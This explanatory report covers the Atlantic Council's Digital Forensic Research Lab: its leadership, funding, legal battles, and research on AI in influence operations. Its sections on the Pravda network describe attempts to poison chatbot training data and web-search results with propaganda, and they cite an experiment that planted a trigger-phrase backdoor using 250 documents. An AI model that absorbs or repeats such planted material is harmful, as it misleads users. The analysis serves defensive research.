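# The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab: its leadership and its work on AI

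## What is the Digital Forensic Research Lab, and who leads it?

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is a research centre of the Atlantic Council, a Washington, DC think tank on international affairs. Its staff have investigated online manipulation since 2016, first around Russia's wars and later around elections on several continents. The lab's senior director, Graham Brookie, is also the Atlantic Council's vice president for technology programs and strategy. He was a White House and National Security Council official under President Obama.

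The lab mainly studies influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway a public by deceptive means such as fake accounts or false news sites. Its staff use open-source research, meaning they investigate using publicly available evidence such as posts, images, web records and advertising archives. They try both to detect operations and to attribute them, which means making a claim, backed by evidence, about who is behind them. People who run such operations now also use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request.

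### Origins and the change of director

According to the DFRLab, the Atlantic Council set up the lab in 2016 to analyse disinformation about Russia's invasion of eastern Ukraine and to prove from open sources that Russia was present there. The team had already been doing this kind of work. Menn (2018) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. think tank's tiny lab helps Facebook battle fake social media*, that it first drew notice by using geotagged selfies to show that Russian soldiers were in Ukraine. In April 2016 the Atlantic Council published *Distract Deceive Destroy*, a report on Russia in which Maksymilian Czuperski, Eliot Higgins, Ben Nimmo and two co-authors used the same methods.

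Czuperski is the earliest director on record. He held the post by February 2017, when, according to the Atlantic Council, he went on CNN to discuss *Breaking Aleppo*, the lab's report on the last months of the battle for that Syrian city. Brookie joined as managing editor in May 2017, according to the Council's press release on his promotion. He was acting director by May 2018. The Council named him director on 22 June 2018, the date of the release, while the team was running a conference in Berlin.

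Two accounts of these years conflict with that record. Menn called Brookie the lab's founder, but Brookie joined the year after it began. The DFRLab's staff page for him, *Graham Brookie*, dates his appointment to the time "when it was launched as a center". That may refer to a change in the lab's standing within the Council, since Czuperski was already its director at least sixteen months earlier.

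Brookie's background is in national security and communications. His longest government job was advising the president's assistant for homeland security and counterterrorism, the senior White House aide on those subjects and on cybersecurity. In his last government job, he was an adviser for strategic communications and worked on digital strategy and on a coherent public record of Obama's foreign policy. He also served in the National Security Council's directorates for East Asia and for the Middle East and North Africa.

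### Who runs what

The lab is now one of five programmes in the Atlantic Council Technology Programs (ACtech). The other four are the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the GeoTech Center, the Democracy + Tech Initiative and the Capacity Building Initiative, which is the newest of the four. The Atlantic Council still described the group this way on a page with items from November 2026.

The lab used to include some of the programmes that now operate alongside it. In April 2024 the Atlantic Council still placed the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which works on cybersecurity and geopolitics, under the DFRLab. The Democracy + Tech Initiative, which works on how digital technology is funded, built and governed, also began inside the lab. The DFRLab's announcement of 17 June 2021, *Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab Launches Democracy + Tech Initiative*, names Rose Jackson, a former technology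 executive and diplomat, as the initiative's first head. Brookie's staff page gives 2019 as the launch year, but an announcement made on the day is better evidence than a biography written years later.

Brookie heads the lab as senior director. As vice president, he also oversees all five programmes, coordinates the Council's wider work on technology and promotes collaboration across its sixteen programmes and centres. Tess deBlanc-Knowles is senior director of ACtech as a whole and, according to her biography, oversees the same five programmes. The DFRLab's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles* listed her under that title in May 2026, and the Atlantic Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles* still did in August. Neither her biography nor Brookie's specifies how they divide the work. Their titles suggest that she manages the group and he has a broader role above her, but this is a guess.

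DeBlanc-Knowles is the leader with a career in AI policy. She was director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. At the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, she co-chaired the task force on a National AI Research Resource and led the 2023 update of the government's strategic plan for AI research. She was also the National Science Foundation's special assistant for AI.

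Emerson Brooking is the lab's director of strategy and a resident senior fellow, according to the DFRLab's page *Emerson T. Brooking* as of April 2026. He oversees its work to identify, expose and disrupt foreign information manipulation. Brooking joined in March 2019 as a resident fellow, according to a press release collected in the Atlantic Council's *Disinformation English*. He took leave from 2022 to 2023 to advise the Pentagon on cyber policy, and co-wrote its 2023 cyber strategy.

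It is unclear who heads the lab's research. In May 2026, the DFRLab's page *Layla Mashkoor* listed Mashkoor, a former reporter at *The National* in Abu Dhabi, as deputy director of research. A September copy of the Atlantic Council's page, also titled *Layla Mashkoor*, lists her as "Former Deputy Managing Editor". That title may only refer to the job she held before her promotion, or it may mean that she has left. Neither page names a full director of research.

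It is also unclear who has directed the Democracy + Tech Initiative since Jackson. The lab wrote in March 2026, on its page *Konstantinos Komaitis*, that he leads the Council's work on global digital governance and democracy from within the initiative, but his title is resident senior fellow.

### Size and output

When Menn visited in August 2018, the Washington staff was four people, who worked around three desks in an office twelve feet square. According to Brookie's staff page, which has items as late as November 2026, the DFRLab has over three dozen staff in seventeen countries. The DFRLab describes itself as having more than 30 experts and staff on five continents.

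An older biography, Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie*, describes the lab as having more than 50 experts on six continents. It dates from some time after the Democracy + Tech Initiative began, so the lab may have shrunk since. But the lower count could also be due to the reorganisation, if the older figure included people whose programmes are now separate.

By October 2026 the Atlantic Council credited the lab with over 1,000 investigations since 2016. The Council did not say what counts as an investigation, so the total may include both short articles and long reports. Most of the investigations the lab published in late 2025 dealt with Russian or pro-Russian campaigns in countries such as Moldova, Armenia and Georgia. AI has become a large part of the lab's policy commentary. In October 2026, six of the ten newest items on its Council page were about AI.

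The lab's other main activity is training. According to Brookie's biography, it has trained and connected over 4,000 "emerging experts" in more than 150 countries. The Atlantic Council's 2025/2026 annual report lists 55 training sessions and more than 1,200 trainees in 2025, but those figures cover ACtech as a whole.

The lab's best-known course, Digital Sherlocks, has taught open-source investigation since 2019. In early 2026 the DFRLab announced that the course would return that year after a pause. The announcement included no start date, and its only explanation for the pause was a reference to "this challenging time for our community".

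### Who pays for it

Governments, technology companies and foundations have supported the lab or its parent, though the public evidence is patchy. The British government was among the Atlantic Council's largest donors in 2018, according to Menn. The Libertarian Institute's *Media Ignore Government Influence on Facebook's Plan to Fight Government Influence* (2018), a hostile account, also names the US State Department and the US Navy as donors. These donations went to the Council and may not have reached the lab. LittleSis, a database of links between influential people and organisations, lists Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, as a donor to the lab itself.

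Facebook is the lab's best-documented funder. The company announced a partnership with the Council on 17 May 2018, after criticism that it had failed to stop Russian propaganda before the 2016 US election. Vanian reported in *Fortune* that the lab would give Facebook "real-time insights and updates on emerging threats" during elections around the world (*Facebook Partners With the Atlantic Council to Fight Election Propaganda*, 2018). Brookie expected doubts about the arrangement and wrote that "a healthy skepticism is a vital part of digital resilience". Facebook donated to the lab the same month. Neither side disclosed the sum, but Brookie told Menn it was enough to put the company at the top of the Council's donor list, alongside the British government.

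The lab's first large test came that summer, when Facebook gave it eight suspicious pages 24 hours before taking down a network on 31 July, according to DFRLab's *#DigitalSherlocks* (2019). Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts whose operators posed as leftists and minority activists. It said it did not know who was responsible, and its security chief, Alex Stamos, argued that a company lacks the information to connect an operation with a government's political goals. The lab's researchers then pointed out during Facebook's news conference that the pages closely resembled Russian ones from 2016.

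As Menn observed, this division of labour helped Facebook because an outside group could make the politically awkward statements while the company kept its distance. The lab got early access to evidence that nobody else outside the company could see, but Facebook, a major donor, chose which pages its researchers saw first. This does not show that Facebook shaped the findings, and the lab also brought cases to the company. In 2018, after the lab's research exposed a Brazilian network that sold likes and followers, Facebook acted against it.

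It is uncertain whether the lab lost funding in 2025 and 2026. The pause in training and the lower staff figure are consistent with cuts. The Reform Compass' commentary *First They Came for Civil Society* is too, as it counts the lab among groups that slowed down or went "underground" under lawsuits and political attack. None of this evidence documents the loss of a grant.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

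The lab's independence came under much heavier attack over its work on the 2020 US presidential election. That summer it joined the Election Integrity Partnership with the Stanford Internet Observatory (where Stamos had gone after leaving Facebook), researchers at the University of Washington and the analysis firm Graphika. The partnership's analysts looked for false claims about how the election worked, such as wrong voting procedures or baseless allegations of fraud. They collected these claims in reports called tickets, which they sent to the platform when they thought a claim broke its rules.

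Republicans in Congress came to regard this as censorship by proxy. *The Weaponization of 'Disinformation' Pseudo-experts and Bureaucrats*, a House Judiciary Committee staff report published on 6 November 2023, accused the federal government and universities of pressing companies to suppress "true information, jokes, and political opinions", mostly to the disadvantage of conservatives.

One of its main exhibits was a July 2020 email from Brookie to a colleague. Fox News quoted him as writing that "we just set up an election integrity partnership at the request of DHS/CISA", referring to the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Brookie added that the two sides spoke weekly. CISA's executive director, Brandon Wales, replied that the agency "does not and has never censored speech or facilitated censorship".

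The lab's side of the argument appears in a joint statement by the Election Integrity Partnership, written during the 2022 election cycle and so before the House report. According to the partnership:

- Its own analysts first found 79% of the incidents they examined.
- CISA sent it no examples of possible misinformation, and it sent no reports to companies on the agency's behalf.
- Each company decided for itself what to do with a report, and many posts stayed up.
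- Philanthropic grants to the member organisations paid for most of the operation. Federal science funding came later, for research on the data.

The partnership also pointed out that its link with CISA began under the first Trump administration, whose lawyers reviewed and approved it. The partnership had invited both national party committees to submit reports, and the Democratic committee sent four while the Republican committee did not answer.

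The statement presents the tie to CISA as help that the researchers offered the agency, but Brookie wrote in his email that the agency had asked for the partnership. Critics in Public's *New Documents Reveal US Department Of Homeland Security Conspiracy* read the email as proof that the partnership had misdescribed its origins. The partnership had other government ties. The House report found that at least four Stanford students worked for CISA while the partnership was running, and emails in the Washington Examiner's *DHS recommended State Department contact 2020 election 'censorship' group* show that a State Department employee took part as an analyst.

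These records make it hard to call the partnership separate from government, but they are much weaker evidence for the central charge. Officials could have asked for the project without choosing which posts it reported, and companies could have acted on its reports without being forced to. The 79% figure is relevant to who chose the posts, although it is the partnership's own count.

The critics won early victories in court but later lost most of what they had gained. In a suit by Missouri and others against the Biden administration, a federal judge in Louisiana issued an injunction in 2023 that barred officials from collaborating with the partnership. Neither the partnership nor Stanford was a party to the case, as Stanford University (2024) complained in a brief to the Supreme Court. In June 2024 the Court threw out the case by six votes to three. Howe explained in *Justices side with Biden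 over government's influence on social media content moderation* that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the suit, because they had shown no "concrete link" between officials' conduct and the restrictions on their posts. The majority also criticised the appeals court for attributing every platform decision at least partly to the government, in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Rejects Conspiracy Theory Behind Murthy v Missouri*.

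The ruling was about standing, so the Court never decided whether officials had violated the First Amendment. The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. CISA and two health authorities agreed that for ten years they would not threaten companies into removing protected speech, according to *Government Censorship Case Ends With New Limits on Agency Pressure*, an account by the advocacy group Standing for Freedom Center. The settlement places no duty on the lab.

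A second suit, *Hines v. Stamos*, did name the Atlantic Council. America First Legal, a conservative group that Stephen Miller founded, filed it in May 2023 for a health activist and the owner of the website The Gateway Pundit. In July 2024, Judge Terry Doughty refused to send the case to arbitration, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Arbitration of Suit Alleging Stanford Internet Observatory et al. Collaborated*. He also denied two motions to dismiss it and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence, according to America First Legal's announcement, *U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council, and Aspen Institute's*. By July 2026 the defendants had won, according to one of them, Renée DiResta, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory. She stressed that all of them, including the lab, were private actors.

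After the Atlantic Council handed records to the House committee, the cable channel One America News (OAN) demanded the same records for its defence in an unrelated defamation case. In a March 2024 court filing, OAN complained that the Council had not produced any documents. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech, condemned the committee's inquiry as an effort to intimidate researchers. Nina Jankowicz (2025), a disinformation researcher, told Congress in April 2025 that the allegations against the partnership were based on cherry-picked data.

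### The raids in Georgia

The lab's staff have faced more direct pressure abroad. On the morning of 24 October 2024, two days before Georgia's parliamentary elections, investigators from the country's finance ministry raided the homes of two DFRLab staff members, according to a statement by Brookie that the Atlantic Council published that day. The day before the raids, the Council had published an analysis by Eto Buziashvili, who writes for the lab, of direct and indirect Russian meddling in the elections. The timing is suspicious but does not establish a motive. The lab has kept working on Georgia, and in November 2025 it published an investigation of three websites that passed on material from sanctioned Russian outlets to Georgian readers.

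## How does the lab investigate influence operations that use AI, and what has it found?

The lab's researchers usually start by looking for accounts or websites that share creation dates, text, images or code in ways that would be unlikely if unrelated people ran them. They compare these with previously exposed operations. They assess separately whether the operators used AI, and that assessment is often the least certain part of a report.

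AI has three roles in these cases. Operators use it to make content, such as profile pictures and voiceovers. They can also use it to run accounts, for instance by having a language model write replies. Finally, chatbots can repeat false claims when answering questions, whether or not anyone intended this. The lab has published much more about AI-made content and chatbots than about accounts run by AI. In its studies, the lab counts posts, views and wrong answers but does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

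### A network of fake Americans and Canadians on X

DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) shows the lab's method most clearly. The lab found more than fifty sockpuppets, or accounts with invented identities, on X. Most claimed to belong to people in the United States. They reposted, liked and replied to posts by supporters of Israel, and sometimes backed Donald Trump against Joe Biden. The report does not explain how the lab found the first accounts, but the lab and other investigators had already exposed a similar network.

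The strongest sign of coordination was timing. The lab used an online tool to look up when each account was opened. More than twenty were opened in June and July 2016, eight on 30 April 2024 and five on 7 May 2024. Two accounts opened a day apart had no posts until 21 January 2024, when they began posting within four minutes of each other. Another account, which had not posted since 2018, resumed posting that day and posed as an employee of the US tax agency.

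Other signs were weaker. Twenty accounts had Israeli and US flags next to their names, as do many real supporters of Israel. At least five replaced an automatically generated handle with one that matched their display name. Two accounts with the surnames Ashford and Ashburn claimed to live in towns with those names. One account had earlier shared a Bengali poster about politics in Bangladesh, so the lab suspected that the operators had hijacked or bought the account.

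The lab then examined the profile pictures and used a reverse image search to trace those of 18 accounts to existing photographs. At least 35 accounts had pictures that may have come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator often used for faces. The lab found the usual signs of GAN portraits in the network: mismatched earrings, errors in the hair, inconsistent reflections in the eyes, and eyes in the same position from picture to picture. Four pictures still had the watermark of StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN.

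AI use is close to certain for those four pictures. Identifying the other suspected GAN portraits depends on a trained person's judgement of visual flaws. A few accounts had more realistic pictures without the usual GAN errors. The lab pointed to their similar poses, lighting and blurred backgrounds as signs of AI use, though ordinary portraits often have blurred backgrounds too. It also pointed to a man whose T-shirt read "TRUIP", possibly meant to be "Trump". The lab acknowledged that such images are difficult to verify.

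The lab also suggested that AI might have written some of the biographies, citing two accounts whose biographies were almost identical and both began with a stray quotation mark. The match is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote the text.

The lab did not say who was behind the network. The earlier case had come much closer to an attribution, mainly because other organisations had their own evidence. Meta removed over 500 Facebook accounts and linked them to Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm. *The New York Times*, *Haaretz* and the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had funded the work. The lab said it did not know whether the new accounts were connected to such campaigns or only resembled them.

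A month later, DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) described another network of over fifty accounts, again with seemingly AI-generated pictures. The accounts accused Qatar of sponsoring disorder at American universities. This time the lab found evidence of a possible link to an earlier network that had attacked the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

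Some posts from the November network reached people outside it. One had more than 1.1 million views, and another had over 90,000 views and thousands of replies and likes. But many of the replies from apparently real users were negative, so the DFRLab's engagement figures don't measure support.

### Why AI use is hard to prove

Outside researchers can see a finished post but not the tool that made it. The company that runs an AI model can check its own records, and OpenAI found that the Stoic network had used its tools to create content. Prosecutors can also get evidence that is unavailable to researchers. Security Management's *Russian Bot Farm Allegedly Used AI to Impersonate Americans Online* describes US court documents about nearly 1,000 fake American accounts on X. The Justice Department alleged that a deputy editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the accounts, and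 that generative AI produced text and images for their profiles. The lab had no such records for the November network, so it wrote "possibly".

Visual clues also become less useful as image generators improve. The lab's count of 35 could be too low, because a count based on flaws such as mismatched earrings will miss pictures made by better models. It could also be too high if ordinary editing caused some of the flaws.

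Websites can leave firmer evidence. During the 2024 French snap elections, the lab investigated franceencolere.fr ("France in anger"). It extracted the site's whole article database through the WordPress REST API, which supplies posts as structured data. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) found that most of the 5,486 articles were reposts from infosindependants.fr, a defunct Russian-sponsored site. The reposts' code still contained links to the old site.

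This is strong evidence of a connection between the two sites, but the evidence of AI use came from the security company Recorded Future. It had found that the old site used language models and probably belonged to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that impersonates news outlets. In a separate assessment just before the vote, Recorded Future (2024) judged that the effect of Russian and Iranian operations on French public opinion had very likely been negligible so far.

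### AI-made videos and automated accounts

The lab's clearest example of large-scale AI-made content comes from TikTok. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) identified at least 24 accounts that had posted hundreds of videos, often with AI-generated narration. The videos drew millions of views, but bot-like accounts helped spread the material, so some of that activity may not have come from real people.

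The same report covers Operation Undercut, which runs alongside Doppelganger and uses AI-edited videos and images. Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) supports this account. It also found AI voiceovers, and concluded that Russia's Social Design Agency was "almost certainly" responsible. Russian operators were still using similar methods before the November 2026 US midterms, when they circulated AI-manipulated videos of celebrities, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

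The lab has provided less evidence about accounts run by AI. In July 2025, the DFRLab published an analysis of 3,634 automated accounts that spread pro-Russian propaganda in Telegram channels used by people in occupied Ukraine. Automation does not require generative AI, though, because a simple script can post text that a person wrote in advance.

Clemson University's *Digital Yard Signs* (2024) describes a clearer case, in which at least 686 accounts with conservative personas used language models to reply to real users' posts. They posted over 130,000 times from March 2024, mainly about the presidential campaign, several congressional races and issues such as a North Carolina voting law. That is about 190 posts per account, but it doesn't measure how many people read them.

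Large or skilful operations do not always reach a large audience. In April 2026 the DFRLab reported on Spamouflage, a China-linked network that targeted elections to the Tibetan parliament-in-exile, and found "growing sophistication but limited reach". It also judged that Armenian media had been resilient to Russian content before the country's 2026 elections. However, it found that coordinated accounts had spread a fake *Politico* story about Armenian tomatoes in eighteen languages within 29 hours.

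### Grok and the Israel-Iran war

With chatbots, nobody has to work out whether AI was involved. The harder problem is finding out how often they mislead people.

Since March 2025, users of X have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post to ask whether the post is true. X has no third-party fact-checking programme (Euronews, 2025) and relies on Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. Many people therefore turned to Grok when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025.

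For DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Esteban Ponce de Leon and a colleague collected about 450,000 posts that Grok made in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to pick out those related to the conflict, which left nearly 130,000. Almost half of these were about misinformation and verification. They did not report how accurately GPT-4.1 sorted the posts.

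The study's error rate comes from a much smaller sample. An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had over 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure was 34% including replies that treated the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Some replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other. Others said the footage contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

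The Community Note improved Grok's replies. Grok began citing the note about a minute after the earliest screenshot that shows it, and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still treated the footage as real. The improvement suggests that Grok relied more on human corrections than on any ability to recognise AI video.

Grok could also be wrong when it cited accurate news. When users asked about another AI-generated video that showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited real reports from CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN and concluded that the video appeared genuine.

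The 31% figure comes from one video, so it is not a general error rate for Grok. The researchers also found that Grok did well on a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent. The post had over four million views, and in over 170 replies Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. The DFRLab did not measure how many people read Grok's answers or believed them. AI companies had not published figures on how often people ask chatbots about the news, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025). In a Reuters Institute survey covering dozens of countries, about 7% of people used AI to get news.

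Later tests suggest that the problem continued and was not confined to Grok. In February 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was about to publish articles on. It found multiple errors, including some about footage of the new war with Iran. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* found that Grok identified an old video from Gaza as recent footage of Tehran and gave inconsistent answers about an AI-generated video of Iranians pledging allegiance to the Supreme Leader's son. These tests confirm that such errors occur, but fact-checkers choose difficult and disputed claims, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

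### The Pravda network and chatbots

The lab has also studied the Pravda network, which may be a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots, whereas Grok's mistakes did not require anyone to target Grok. The network, also called Portal Kombat, consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* counts more than 3.7 million articles, using a public dashboard built with the Finnish company CheckFirst.

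NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, believes that Pravda aims to affect chatbots' answers rather than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The lab now thinks so too. A chatbot that searches the web may find a Pravda article and cite it. Or a developer may include Pravda articles in the text used to train a model, and the model could then repeat their claims without any search. Developers can block a website from search results fairly easily, but removing something that a model has already learned is much harder.

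DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint study with CheckFirst, looked for signs of both. It found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 pages of Wikipedia, which developers use to train models. Russian pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian pages 580, and English pages 133. It also found 153 Community Notes on X that cited Pravda, but most did so to debunk a false claim or point out a connection to Russian propaganda, so a count of links can overstate how far the network's claims have spread.

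The evidence on chatbots themselves was thin. In what they called a "simple test", the researchers checked whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity would warn users about Pravda content. None did, even when their sources included reports that had exposed the network. The researchers did not report how many questions they asked, and the study does not show how often a normal question leads to a Pravda article.

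The two organisations' public statements went further. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* said that the operation "succeeds" at polluting language models, and the Atlantic Council wrote that Russian tropes "are rewriting the story of Russia's war in Ukraine".

NewsGuard's own audit gives stronger evidence that chatbots repeat these claims. The chatbots echoed Pravda's narratives about a third of the time, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. But NewsGuard asked about false stories it knew the network had spread, so the share would presumably be much lower for the questions people normally ask.

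DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) looked more carefully at training data by examining Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. About 40,000 English-language Pravda pages were in the archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, which has roughly two billion pages, they would make up only about one page in 50,000.

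Being in the archive does not mean that a model learned from a page, because developers filter the data first. To check, the researchers gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, and looked at whether it produced the rest. They used a base model, which simply continues text, because the further training behind a chatbot hides what the model has memorised. The results were mixed:

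- **Pravda:** they could not run a useful test. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.
- **RT:** the model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article with a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- **Doppelganger:** the model reproduced nothing from the operation's site Reliable Russian News, although the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages.
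- **Glassbridge:** this network of Chinese public relations firms mostly failed to get its articles into the archive at all. Its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run. Some press releases on its sites did get through, and the model could recite one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

There is good evidence that a model can memorise state propaganda, but none yet that a model has memorised Pravda's. The DFRLab nevertheless wrote that Pravda's pages would "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cited an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. However, that experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, which is a different task from changing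 a model's account of the war in Ukraine, especially when the training data also includes a lot of accurate reporting.

The lab's advice is sounder than its prediction. The lab recommends that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl and filter out propaganda before training. It worries most about smaller developers and those who release open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they rely more on public data and often filter it less.

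### New York and China

On 2 July 2026 Newsroom America summarised a report by the lab on a foreign influence operation that targeted French elections and "extended to the New York City mayoral race". The public learned of the French targeting first, but New York voted in 2025, before the French local elections of March 2026.

Viginum, the French government's service for detecting foreign digital interference, made the connection before the lab did. Stargardter (2026) reported for Reuters in June that Viginum had traced the French operation to an Israeli firm called BlackCore. Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said that the same methods appeared to have been used in New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo, and that investigators had been unable to identify who commissioned the French campaign. Reuters had reported a month earlier that French authorities suspected BlackCore of smearing three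 mayoral candidates from the hard-left party France Unbowed, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*.

Others have since confirmed part of this account. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined BlackCore's digital infrastructure in its *Research Note* (2026) and found that the firm had trained government employees in Angola, including by launching a supervised influence operation. That supports the claim that BlackCore sells such services, but it is not evidence about New York. In France, victims of the operation and people familiar with it called it an unprecedented attack on the country's democracy, according to Middle East Eye's *Attack on our democracy* (2026), but that does not show how many people it reached. Newsroom America's summary does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the New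 York operation used it.

The lab plans to launch a report on China's "narrative infrastructure" on 7 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says the term covers the institutions, technologies and distribution channels that Beijing uses to promote its preferred narratives abroad, including state media, local partnerships, digital platforms and AI. Kenton Thibaut, the lab's senior resident fellow for China, is due to speak at the launch with Katja Drinhausen of the Mercator Institute for China Studies. The Atlantic Council's *Examining China's narrative infrastructure and global influence* (2026) says the discussion will also cover policy responses. The lab has not yet released the report's findings.

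## What has the lab said about generative AI and elections, and has it held up?

In 2024 the lab's researchers expected generative AI to make familiar election threats cheaper and more common, but not to transform the US presidential election. Evidence from that year mostly supports this prediction. Their view that AI gave hackers little help is now out of date, and so is the study they used to judge how persuasive AI-written text is. The lab published very little about AI and the November 2026 midterms.

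### "Apocalypse later?"

The lab's fullest statement on the subject is *Apocalypse later?*, by Dean Jackson, then a nonresident fellow at the lab, and Meghan Conroy, a former fellow. It came out on 17 October 2024, less than three weeks before the election.

The research began with nine interviews with people in philanthropy, technology, academia, advocacy and political campaigns. The lab then surveyed a wider group of experts, who rated hypothetical scenarios by likelihood and impact. Many of them discussed the scenarios in focus groups on 31 January 2024. Jackson and Conroy did not say how many people answered the survey, so it is hard to know how much weight to give phrases such as "most survey respondents". The focus groups met more than eight months before publication, although Jackson and Conroy added later events.

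Their main conclusion was that AI would let more people carry out existing kinds of deception and cyberattack, and more often. They expected the damage to build up slowly, "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack". In their final assessment, they rated no scenario as both highly likely and highly dangerous. They rated three as highly likely and moderately dangerous: mass-produced clickbait sites, a deepfake released late in the campaign, and fake evidence of election fraud made with AI.

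The findings on violence do not fit this assessment well. Most respondents thought that AI-made falsehoods were likely to contribute to election violence. Jackson and Conroy wrote that the impact could be catastrophic, but added that the United States could have election violence even without AI. The final assessment also drew on interviews, focus groups and earlier research, which may explain why it was milder than the survey results.

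Many of the experts doubted that a fake video of a presidential candidate would do much harm, because national news organisations would quickly debunk it. They also pointed out that a fake does not have to be good to spread. In 2020, a video crudely edited without generative AI to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk spread widely, perhaps because it appealed to people who already disliked her.

They were more worried about three other kinds of target or fake:

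- **Local races:** many local newspapers have closed or cut staff, so there are fewer reporters to expose a fake.
- **Women candidates:** someone made AI-generated sexual images of Cara Hunter, a Northern Ireland politician, during her 2022 campaign. Women who stood in Bangladesh's 2024 election faced similar attacks.
- **Audio:** a fake recording costs pennies, needs only a few minutes of real speech and is harder to detect than a fake video. In the best-known American case, a robocall in Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the Democratic primary.

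Language models can also fill clickbait sites or let automated accounts hold conversations, but people don't have more time to read the extra text. Campaign text messages seemed to work well in 2020, but by 2024 many voters treated them as spam. One interviewee said of robocalls, "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter." Some experts made an exception for emergencies, when rumours can spread before reporters have checked the facts.

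The experts disagreed most clearly about voter suppression, such as messages that trick people into not voting. One thought AI would make these messages "one hundred times more believable". Another thought an office of a hundred low-paid workers could do the same without AI. Jackson and Conroy noted that even a small operation could matter if it reached the right voters in a close state, and that messages in minority languages might be harder to detect.

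### The liar's dividend

The experts' most widely shared concern was loss of public trust. If people find it too hard to work out what is real, they may stop trying. Public figures can then benefit from the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-made. Jackson and Conroy's examples include Roger Stone, an ally of Donald Trump, who said a potentially incriminating recording of his voice was an AI forgery.

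Their main example, by contrast, involves a real photo. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to create the crowd in a photo of one of her rallies. According to a viral argument, the photo had to be fake because the side of her plane didn't reflect the crowd. But the plane was angled away from the crowd. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures.

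The liar's dividend usually refers to someone accused of wrongdoing escaping blame by calling the evidence fake. In this case, Trump was denying evidence that his opponent was popular, not responding to an accusation. The tactic can therefore be used against any inconvenient fact, including the size of a crowd or, potentially, a vote count. Jackson and Conroy did not measure how many people believed him.

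A related danger is perception hacking, in which an attack damages confidence in an election whether or not it affects any votes. For instance, if attackers take a county's election website offline, voters may assume they also broke into the voting machines, even though the two systems are separate.

### What Jackson and Conroy recommended

Jackson and Conroy wanted the public to check suspicious claims against trustworthy sources instead of judging whether a picture or recording seems artificial. Some participants described detection tools as "less accurate than a coin flip". They also warned that alarming campaigns about deepfakes could backfire by teaching people to doubt everything.

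For similar reasons, they thought verifying official messages, such as those from election boards, would be simpler than labeling all AI content. Labels can mislead because people may assume that unlabeled content is genuine.

They asked Congress to ban voter suppression and deceptive election practices regardless of the technology used. The New Hampshire robocall supports this approach, since the authorities could investigate it under older laws. They also wanted rules on when political advertisements must disclose AI use, more attention to freely downloadable models, and better access to platform data for outside researchers.

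Later tests support the lab's advice about detection. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. But the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories.

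### The Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker

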